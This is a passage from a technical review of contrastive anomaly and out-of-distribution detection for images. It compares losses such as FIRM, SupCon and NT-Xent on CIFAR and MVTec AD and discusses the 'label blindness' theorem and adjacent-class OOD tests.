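Comparing each test image with the center of the normal data, rather than with its five nearest training images, helps locate the problem, because this works well only if the normal images form one compact group. The change lowered the CIFAR-10 score from 93.0% to 84.2% for NT-Xent, but only from 87.0% to 85.3% for SupCon and from 93.4% to 92.8% for FIRM. SupCon therefore seems to group the normal images successfully, and its problem is more likely that anomalies end up among them.

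Training was also less stable with merged outliers. Lunardi and colleagues measured the area under the learning curve, which is roughly the average AUROC over training. On CIFAR-10 it was 91.9% for FIRM and 64.3% for SupCon, far below SupCon's reported AUROC of 86.5%. FIRM plateaued after about 400 of the 2,000 epochs.

### How much FIRM gains over NT-Xent

FIRM's advantage over SupCon is large, but its advantage over NT-Xent depends on how test images are scored. When Lunardi and colleagues scored each test image by its five nearest training images instead of one, FIRM's lead over NT-Xent shrank from 1.2 points to 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.5 points to 0.2 on CIFAR-100. When they averaged the score over four rotations and ten crops of each test image, the lead on CIFAR-10 grew to 2.1 points (95.3% against 93.2%).

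The small average difference on CIFAR-100 hides large differences between groups. FIRM did worse than NT-Xent on eight of the 20. Taking the groups in the dataset's standard order, these are some of the AUROCs with five nearest images:

| Normal group | NT-Xent | FIRM |
|---|---|---|
| Household furniture | 82.2% | 92.4% |
| Medium-sized mammals | 85.3% | 89.0% |
| Flowers | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Invertebrates other than insects | 81.8% | 76.7% |
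| Insects | 87.2% | 77.8% |

A chair has a clear upright position, but an insect or a flower seen from above often doesn't, so a rotated image of one may be just another normal image. FIRM then gathers some normal images into a compact group and pushes out others that look just like them. NT-Xent pushes all images apart anyway, so normal images mistaken for outliers do less additional harm.

Lunardi and colleagues give the same explanation for airplanes, on which FIRM scored 89.7% and NT-Xent 90.8%. Rotating an airplane against the sky often produces another plausible picture of an airplane, and the problem gets worse when normal images have many positives. On Cats-vs-Dogs, FIRM beat NT-Xent when one species was normal (91.1% against 85.0%) but scored lower when the other was (89.8% against 91.2%).

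FIRM worked best with small batches, as DROC had, and with a temperature of 0.2. At that temperature, multiplying the similarity by the length of the embedding, as CSI does, made no consistent difference. Scores that include the length worked best at a temperature of 0.4, close to the 0.5 in CSI, so the low temperature may partly explain why length helped so little.

With its best score, FIRM reached 95.4% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on CIFAR-100, ahead of CSI's 94.3% and 89.6%. Lunardi and colleagues didn't include UniCon-HA in that comparison, though it had scored the same on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 points higher on CIFAR-100. Dropping the weights and the losses at earlier stages may therefore have hurt performance on varied normal data.

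### The same defects under three losses

Artificial defects have no natural groups, so Lunardi and colleagues could compare only three losses on MVTec AD. They made the defects with Natural Synthetic Anomalies, which blends patches into the image without a visible seam, and trained on whole photographs with small shifts and color changes as the aligned augmentations. The mean AUROC was 90.0% for NT-Xent, 84.3% for SupCon and 95.0% for FIRM. These are some of the results by category:

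| Category | NT-Xent | SupCon | FIRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screw | 72.7% | 39.8% | 96.7% |
| Capsule | 80.7% | 73.6% | 92.8% |
| Metal nut | 95.9% | 80.8% | 98.6% |
| Carpet | 65.4% | 67.6% | 75.2% |
| Transistor | 94.3% | 81.8% | 93.1% |
| Pill | 90.0% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| Wood | 87.2% | 96.8% | 87.5% |

Screws account for about a third of FIRM's lead over NT-Xent. Without them, NT-Xent averages 91.2% and FIRM averages 94.8%. NT-Xent's result on screws also had a standard deviation of 10.7 points between runs, while FIRM's varied by only half a point.

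SupCon beat FIRM by 4.2 points on pills and 9.3 on wood, even though it merges unlike defects, which is supposed to be harmful. NT-Xent beat FIRM by 1.2 points on transistors. SupCon may do well on wood because wood's real defects disturb the surface in much the same way as the artificial ones, so a single category of "damaged" is enough. But the carpet results don't fit this explanation well, because carpet is also a texture and SupCon did poorly on it. The experiments don't show how to predict which loss will suit a product.

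The contrastive loss also had no clear advantage over ordinary training on the same kind of defects. Schlüter and colleagues had reached 95.9% with a segmentation network, while FIRM reached 95.0%. FIRM did better on objects (96.8% against 95.6%) and worse on textures (91.3% against 96.3%). FIRM used less information, since the segmentation network learned from labels for every pixel.

### From 95.0% to 99.2%

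FIRM's best result on MVTec AD, 99.2%, uses the same loss that produced 95.0%. For the higher score, Lunardi and colleagues replaced the blended patches with defects made by strength-controllable diffusion, the method used to make the SIA images, and trained on small square crops instead of whole photographs.

The crop method works as follows:

1. For a normal photograph, take two overlapping crops of the product. They form a positive pair, and the crops of all other normal photographs in the batch are positives too.
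2. For a photograph with an artificial defect, take two overlapping crops, at least one of which touches the defect. They are positives only for each other.
3. At test time, divide the photograph into overlapping crops of 32 by 32 pixels and compare each with stored crops from the normal training images. The least familiar crop determines the score of the whole photograph.

With $f$ as the encoder's output and $\{p_m\}$ as the stored crops, the anomaly score is

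$$s(x) = \max_{p \in x}\Big(-\max_m \cos\big(f(p), f(p_m)\big)\Big).$$

The published version omits the minus sign, which would select the most normal crop in the photograph.

A scratch that barely changes the embedding of a whole photograph can fill much of a 32-pixel crop. However, only one of the two crops from a damaged photograph has to overlap the defect. The other may show flawless material, and the loss then pushes it away from other flawless crops.

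Lunardi and colleagues didn't report a run that changed only the defects or only the crops, so their results don't show how much each contributed to the 4.2 points. Evidence from other detectors suggests that the crops mattered more. In RealNet, replacing Natural Synthetic Anomalies with SIA defects raised the score on MVTec AD by only 0.3 points, while Sohn and colleagues improved rotation prediction considerably by training on patches. But RealNet uses pretrained features, which may make it less sensitive to the source of the defects. No one trained NT-Xent or SupCon on the crops, so FIRM's positives might have a smaller advantage there.

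The scores of FIRM and PatchCore are even closer. PatchCore, which uses pretrained features and no artificial outliers, scored 99.0% in the same tests, 0.2 points below FIRM. That gap equals the standard deviation across FIRM's runs. Both methods averaged 99.0% on objects, but FIRM scored higher on textures (99.7% against 99.0%). At locating the defects, both reached 98.1%, and DiffAD, a detector that restores damaged images with a diffusion model, reached 98.3%.

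FIRM therefore shows that a contrastive encoder trained on artificial defects can match pretrained features on this benchmark, but not that artificial defects are necessary for high accuracy or that training on them works better than using a good pretrained encoder.

### Real photographs as negatives

Tack and colleagues report, without giving figures, that training with real photographs from outside the normal data made CSI worse, although outlier exposure greatly improves ordinary classifiers. They explain that the contrastive loss also separates the outside photographs from one another, which is an unnecessary burden because a detector trained on dogs, for example, only has to tell dogs from other things.

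FIRM and UniCon-HA also separate the outliers from one another, yet both improved with outside photographs. UniCon-HA rose from 95.4% to 96.9% on one-class CIFAR-10. Using 300,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, FIRM rose from 95.4% to 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.0% to 94.7% on CIFAR-100. FIRM's CIFAR-10 gain is understated because its 95.4% averages the score over 40 altered copies of each test image, while its 97.6% uses a single copy. With a single copy in both cases, the rise is from 93.4% to 97.6%.

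The most useful evidence comes from a comparison in which Lunardi and colleagues kept the score fixed and varied both the loss and the outliers on CIFAR-10:

| Loss | Rotated copies as outliers | Outside photographs as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| NT-Xent | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| SupCon | 86.5% | 95.5% |
| FIRM | 93.4% | 97.4% |

NT-Xent got slightly worse with outside photographs, which agrees with what Tack and colleagues found, but the FIRM and SupCon results don't fit their explanation. NT-Xent and FIRM separate the outside photographs from one another in the same way. They differ only in whether normal images attract each other, and FIRM scored 5.7 points higher. SupCon, which doesn't separate the photographs from one another, scored 1.9 points below FIRM. The problem in CSI was therefore probably the repulsion between normal images rather than between outliers.

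The SupCon row shows that variety among the merged outliers can't be enough to cause a collapse. SupCon gained nine points with merged outside photographs, and on birds alone it rose from 65.6% to 91.0%. If variety were enough, merging these photographs should have done more harm than merging rotations, since a bridge and a teapot have far less in common than two rotated dogs.

The difficulty of the task is a better explanation. A network can separate upright birds from rotated ones by a single cue, such as the direction of the light, so it need not learn anything else. No single cue separates birds from 300,000 assorted photographs, so the network has to learn what birds look like even if all the photographs share one label. If so, keeping the outliers apart from one another matters most when they are easy to tell from the normal data. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by merging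 sets of outliers that differ in difficulty but are equally varied.

Outside photographs help only if they are related to the anomalies. On Fashion-MNIST, they lowered FIRM's score from 96.8% to 96.2%. A color photograph of a street is easy to tell from a small gray picture of a shirt, so the network can separate them without learning much about how a shirt differs from a coat. The same photographs suit CIFAR-10 much better because they come from the same source.

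UniCon-HA's results were mixed as well. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes as unlabeled normal data, outside photographs changed the AUROC as follows:

| OOD data | UniCon-HA | With outside photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor and outdoor scenes (LSUN), correctly resized | 93.3% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| ImageNet, correctly resized | 97.8% | 98.3% |
| House numbers | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Blends of two CIFAR-10 images | 80.7% | 80.1% |
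| LSUN, with resizing artifacts | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| ImageNet, with resizing artifacts | 98.3% | 95.8% |

The outside photographs improved detection of ordinary pictures of unfamiliar things but worsened detection of everything else, especially the ImageNet pictures with resizing artifacts. Training against ordinary photographs may have made the network more sensitive to objects and less sensitive to such low-level flaws.

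## New classes that look like the training data (2025–2026)

A detector trained on photographs of faces with six expressions may later have to flag a seventh. The new photograph can match a training photograph in the person's age, pose and lighting, and differ only in the mouth and eyebrows. Yang, Yu and Desell argue in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2025) that a detector trained without labels is bound to fail here if the network can solve its training task without the features that distinguish the new class. They call this label blindness.

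### The label blindness theorem

The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(z)$ is the average number of bits needed to record $z$. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ is the number of bits that knowing $a$ reveals about $b$, and it is zero when the two are independent.

Suppose an image $x$ consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first determines the answer $y_1$ to the training task, and the second determines the label that defines novelty. The encoder turns $x$ into a representation $z$. The theorem assumes that $z$ is sufficient, meaning it keeps everything needed to find $y_1$, and that training minimizes the information bottleneck loss

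$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y_1).$$

The first term grows with every bit the representation keeps, and the second rewards bits that help with the task. Under these assumptions, $I(x_2;z) = 0$, so the representation contains no information about $x_2$, the feature that matters.

Rotation prediction on faces is an example. The positions of the eyes and mouth show which way up a face is, whatever its expression. With four equally common rotations, the answer carries 2 bits. With six equally common expressions, the expression carries 2.58 bits. For $\beta = 2$, three possible representations compare as follows:

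| What the representation records | $I(x;z)$ | $I(z;y_1)$ | Loss | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 2.00 | 2.00 | −2.00 | Yes |
| Expression only | 2.58 | 0.00 | 2.58 | No |
| Both | 4.58 | 2.00 | 0.58 | Yes |

The proof works through the same three cases. All sufficient representations have the same second term, so their losses differ only in the first. If the encoder is deterministic, the first term is $H(z)$, which is at least the entropy of the answer. A representation with exactly that entropy contains no information beyond the answer. Since the answer depends only on $x_1$, the representation is independent of $x_2$.

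Choosing different normal classes doesn't help. Removing every surprised face from the training set doesn't change the cues to a face's orientation, so the encoder learns the same representation. Known and new expressions then get the same distribution of anomaly scores, so AUROC is 50%.

Real features are rarely fully independent. For that case, Yang and colleagues turn to Fano's inequality, which limits how well anyone can guess a label $y$ from $z$. If $P(e)$ is the probability of a wrong guess, $H_b(e)$ the entropy of whether the guess is wrong, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ the number of possible labels, then

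$$H_b(e) + P(e)\log(|\mathcal{Y}|-1) \ge H(y) - I(z;y).$$

For the question of whether an expression is known or new, with half the test faces showing new expressions, there are two labels, so the second term is zero and $H(y)$ is 1 bit. If the representation holds no information about the answer, at least 50% of guesses are wrong. The minimum error rate is 32% with 0.1 bits of information and 11% with 0.5 bits. A little relevant information is therefore not enough for a reliable detector.

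### Holding out a quarter of the classes

Standard benchmarks can hide label blindness because the OOD images usually come from another dataset and differ from the normal data in many ways. Yang and colleagues therefore proposed the adjacent OOD test, which holds out a random 25% of a dataset's classes as OOD and trains the model on the rest. In 2019, Ahmed and Courville recommended holding out one class, but the new test uses datasets whose classes look much more alike.

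The three test datasets contained faces with seven expressions, cars in 196 classes defined by make, model and year, and 101 kinds of food. Yang and colleagues resized the images to 64 by 64 pixels for the methods they trained, and averaged results over three random splits. The supervised baseline was a classifier scored by its maximum softmax probability. They also used a diffusion model to fill in hidden squares of an image, then measured how much the result differed from the original. The last method, CLIPN, builds on CLIP and compares each image with the written names of the known classes. The table shows two of its scoring rules.

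| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbors | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| Rotation prediction, nearest neighbors | 46.1% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Diffusion model | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| CLIPN, maximum probability | 58.7% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| CLIPN, "agree to differ" | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

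On faces and cars, every method trained only on unlabeled images performed close to chance. CLIPN did well on cars and food, probably because its pretraining captions often name car models and dishes. It did poorly on facial expressions, possibly because captions with the word "angry" often belong to pictures without a human face, such as a picture of a fist.

The supervised classifier did better, which shows that labels help, but it was still weak. Its FPR95 was 88.2% on faces, 88.8% on cars and 81.1% on food, compared with 95% for random guessing.

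The same SimCLR features worked very well on distant OOD data. With faces, cars or food as the normal data and CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, nearest-neighbor scoring reached 98.1% to 99.8%. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, since a frog differs from a face in features that SimCLR does represent. Yang and colleagues accept that unlabeled detectors are useful where adjacent classes are unlikely or harmless. For example, a collection of Second World War aircraft can be complete, unlike a collection of diseases. And a system that only has to detect whether any disease is present doesn't need to recognize a new disease as new.

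Rotation prediction's score of 46.1% on faces is below chance, which is common when a held-out class resembles the normal data. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) held out each class of a dataset in turn and ran simple detectors on pixels or on an autoencoder's features. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was below 50% in 43% of cases with pixels and in half of cases with features. In those cases, the held-out class lay in the middle of the normal data, and unusual normal images at the edge got higher anomaly scores.

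They measured the overlap by the share of each image's nearest neighbors that belong to another class. Using pixels, this share was 76% for CIFAR-10 and 24% for Fashion-MNIST. Neighbors chosen at random from ten equal-sized classes would give 90%. Reversing the score doesn't solve the problem, because some held-out classes scored above 50% and others below, and a user doesn't know which kind will appear.

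A mistake in the test can also produce low scores. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) got an AUROC of 32.6% when the supposedly new class, office memos, was in the detector's training data, and 91.1% after retraining without memos. The adjacent OOD test keeps the held-out classes out of training, so this mistake can't explain its low scores.

### Real networks keep more than the minimum

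The theorem depends on the assumption that training produces a minimal representation, and rotation prediction gives a simple way to check this. Training shows every photograph in all four rotations, so the correct rotation doesn't depend on the photograph's content. A minimal representation would therefore hold only the 2 bits that identify the rotation, and couldn't be used to tell airplanes from frogs or one expression from another.

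In Yang and colleagues' adjacent test on CIFAR-10, features from rotation prediction reached 71.4%, compared with 77.6% for SimCLR and 85.3% for the supervised classifier. On CIFAR-100, rotation prediction fell to 48.1%, while SimCLR scored 68.8% and the classifier 78.3%. The CIFAR-10 encoder had clearly kept far more information than the rotation alone. So had the network of Gidaris and colleagues, whose rotation-trained features supported a good classifier.

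The theorem therefore can't explain why faces are harder than CIFAR-10, but a looser version of the argument can. A network probably has to learn something about frogs and airplanes to tell which way up they are. It can orient a face by finding the eyes and mouth, without learning how the mouth curves. Even if training doesn't remove features that the task doesn't require, it doesn't push the network to strengthen them.

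SimCLR fits the theorem even less well. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* that each view serves as the other's label in contrastive learning. The minimal representation keeps only what the two views share. Two crops of a face that both include the mouth share its expression, so expression is not independent of the task, and even a minimal representation, by this definition, would retain it.

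SimCLR probably scored only 52.0% on faces because its encoder can match two views without using everything they share. Picking the right photograph from a batch of 512 takes only 9 bits of information, which hair, pose and lighting could supply. Yang and colleagues found some visual evidence for this when they used Grad-CAM to map which parts of a face most affected SimCLR's features. The maps did not emphasize the mouth or eyebrows.

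The theorem assumes that training prefers the representation with the lowest entropy, but *MVEB* (2024) points out that the uniformity term in the contrastive loss favors the highest. This term also scatters a single normal class over the sphere. According to *MVEB*, contrastive learning approaches a minimal representation only when uniformity and alignment are properly balanced, and that balance depends on the temperature.

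Researchers disagree about whether ordinary networks compress their inputs in this way. Yang and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which small networks first learned the task and then discarded irrelevant information. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) review the later evidence in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. One group found no compression with ReLU, the most common activation function. Another found that compression can occur with ReLU if the data contain irrelevant information. Whether researchers find compression also depends heavily on how they estimate mutual information. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that ReLU networks generalized well without compressing.

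The case is weaker for self-supervised learning. Yang and colleagues cite *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) for the claim that this training optimizes for a minimal representation, but the review describes the principle's precise role in self-supervised learning as unclear.

Spiridonov and colleagues' own measurements suggest that networks do lose information, though not only because of what they learn. In nine image classifiers, they tested how well a linear decoder could reconstruct each layer's input from its output. In seven of them, the share of the input's variance that the decoder could recover fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last layer that combines neighboring positions. The main predictor of the loss was how much a layer reduced the number of dimensions of its input. Layers with trained weights didn't consistently retain less information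 than layers with random weights.

### Information that a detector can't use

A score near chance doesn't prove that the relevant information is missing. Fano's inequality guarantees many errors when there is little information, but a high error rate can also have other causes.

Balachandran showed this in 19 tests on networks fine-tuned with labels. He recorded how each network's features changed when he switched off parts of the network. A linear classifier trained on labeled examples of normal and new inputs separated them with an AUROC of 87% to 100%. Detectors fitted only to normal data did not match it. In one test, where the new class was newsgroup messages about Macintosh hardware, the classifier scored 88.2% and the detectors scored between 51% and 60%.

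The difficulty is knowing in advance which features will distinguish the outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues took classifiers trained on ImageNet and removed the feature directions least useful for detecting a particular OOD dataset. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But they needed the OOD data to choose the directions, and the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others. An encoder could likewise represent a smile in a few directions, while hundreds of directions that represent hair and lighting dominate the distance between two faces.

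Nobody has trained such a linear classifier on the encoders from the adjacent OOD test, so it is unclear whether SimCLR discarded the expression or represented it too weakly for a distance-based score to detect. A few labeled examples could fix the second problem but not the first.

### When labels help

Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, had already studied how much labels help with detection. They represent the normal data as a graph in which every augmented image is a point. Without labels, two points are strongly connected if they are likely to be views of the same photograph. Labels add connections between images of the same class. For a suitable contrastive loss, the best embeddings follow directly from this graph, so they can compare training with and without labels mathematically.

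Du and colleagues measure detection by the error of a linear classifier that separates normal from OOD embeddings. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the amount by which labels reduce an upper bound on this error. In simplified form, their result is

$$\mathcal{G} \ge \frac{C\phi}{N+M}\Big[1 + \|A_{\text{OI}}\|^2\big(2N^2 - \|A\|^2\big)\Big]\|q\|^2.$$

Here $N$ and $M$ are the numbers of normal and OOD points, $C$ is a constant and $\phi$ is the weight given to the labels. $A$ contains the connections among normal points before labels are added, $A_{\text{OI}}$ contains those between OOD and normal points, and $q$ describes how strongly each normal point is connected to the labeled classes. Double bars denote the overall size of each table of numbers. The guaranteed benefit grows as the OOD data get closer to the normal data, which increases $\|A_{\text{OI}}\|$, and when the normal data are only loosely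 connected without labels.

If Ragdoll and Sphynx cats are the normal classes, labels should therefore help more in detecting another breed of cat than in detecting dogs. However, the theorem compares upper bounds on the two errors, not the errors themselves.

Experiments with CIFAR-100 as the normal data were consistent with this. Du and colleagues first trained the linear classifier on part of the real OOD dataset and tested it on the rest. On house numbers, AUROC was 99.96% without labels and 99.97% with them. On CIFAR-10, whose images look much more like the normal data, labels raised AUROC from 85.9% to 89.0%.

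They then trained the linear classifier on 300,000 unrelated photographs instead. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 67.7% for the encoder trained with labels and about 55% for the one trained without them. The encoder trained without labels was the same in both experiments, but its AUROC was about 30 points lower with the unrelated photographs. Its features contained much of the relevant information, but the classifier couldn't learn from those photographs which features to use. This is the clearest evidence that poor detection without labels doesn't have to be caused by information missing from the encoder's features, although CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are separate datasets, so this wasn't an adjacent test.

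Labels help only if separating the known classes requires the same features as recognizing the new one. Telling smiles from frowns requires features of the mouth, which also help in recognizing surprise. By contrast, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as the OOD data. Separating those three classes doesn't require the features that distinguish cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis distance on the classifier's features scored only 53.7%, which shows that label blindness can also occur when training uses labels.

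A follow-up from the same group as the theorem extends the argument to supervised networks. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that a classifier trained only on tissue slides doesn't need the features that mark an image as a tissue slide, because every training image has them. It may then accept a picture of something else entirely. They repeated the adjacent OOD test on single-domain datasets such as butterflies, satellite images and diseased leaves, holding out a third of the classes. These are average AUROCs with nearest-neighbor scoring:

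| Encoder | New classes in the same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, without fine-tuning | 65.1% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on class labels | 76.1% | 91.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained with SupCon | 78.0% | 87.8% |
| DINOv2 as a filter, then the fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 99.2% |

The method in the last row first uses DINOv2 to reject images from other domains, then uses the classifier's features on the rest. The two encoders complement each other, but combining them did not improve detection of new classes in the same domain. Yang, Kar and colleagues also acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice, and that detection can be poor even when plenty of relevant information is present.

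### Outliers that change the relevant feature

None of the methods in either adjacent test used artificial outliers as contrastive negatives. The 2025 SimCLR baseline instead treated rotated copies of an image as positives, because random rotation was one of the augmentations it aligned. Tack and colleagues had found that aligning rotated copies makes detection worse on CIFAR-10, so SimCLR might have done somewhat better on the adjacent test without rotation. Yang and colleagues also didn't test rotation prediction in its usual form, because they scored distances between features instead of the rotation loss.

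Rotated negatives, as in CSI, would probably not help much with facial expressions. An encoder can separate an upright face from an upside-down one by the same cues that solve rotation prediction, so the extra negatives don't require it to represent the shape of the mouth. The rest of CSI's loss compares views of the same image, as SimCLR's does, so the encoder can also rely on hair and lighting there.

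If an outlier is made by changing only the mouth, the encoder can't distinguish it from the original without representing something about the mouth. The task is then no longer independent of the facial expression, so the theorem's conditions don't hold and failure isn't guaranteed.

But a detector can still fail when the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose the known expressions are neutral, smiling and frowning, and the outliers are faces with the lips twisted sideways. A minimal representation for this task records only whether the lips are twisted. A surprised face has an open mouth with untwisted lips, so the detector may well accept it. If the outliers had open mouths instead, the detector would probably catch surprise but might miss disgust. As in the 420 tasks of Yoo and colleagues, the result would depend on how well the artificial change matches the real one.

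Whoever designs such outliers must already know that the mouth matters and the hair doesn't. Class labels provide this kind of information, so carefully chosen outliers partly replace them. Random distortions of the main object require less knowledge, but a detector trained on them was worse at telling water birds from land birds than one that used no artificial outliers.

Combining artificial outliers with labels looks more promising. GCOS, which adds outliers in feature space, detected unfamiliar dog breeds almost perfectly, a task that resembles an adjacent test. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also targets OOD inputs close to the known classes. It transforms the features of normal images into artificial outliers and trains a small extra network to map these to shorter vectors than normal features. Both methods rely on features organized by class, and neither uses the outliers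 as negatives in a loss that compares embeddings.

The choice of positives may matter too. FIRM and UniCon-HA pull all normal images together, so on unlabeled faces they would train the encoder to ignore the difference between a smile and a frown. That could remove the features needed to recognize surprise. CSI pushes normal faces apart, so it would not have this effect. On CIFAR-10 without labels, merging the classes did no visible harm, since UniCon-HA detected CIFAR-100 images slightly better than CSI did. But ships and frogs differ in so many ways that this result is weak evidence about facial expressions.

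A direct test would be to train the same encoder on faces under each kind of loss, with either no outliers, rotated faces as negatives, or altered expressions as negatives. Fitting a linear classifier to each encoder's features on labeled examples would show whether the encoder had represented the held-out expressions at all.
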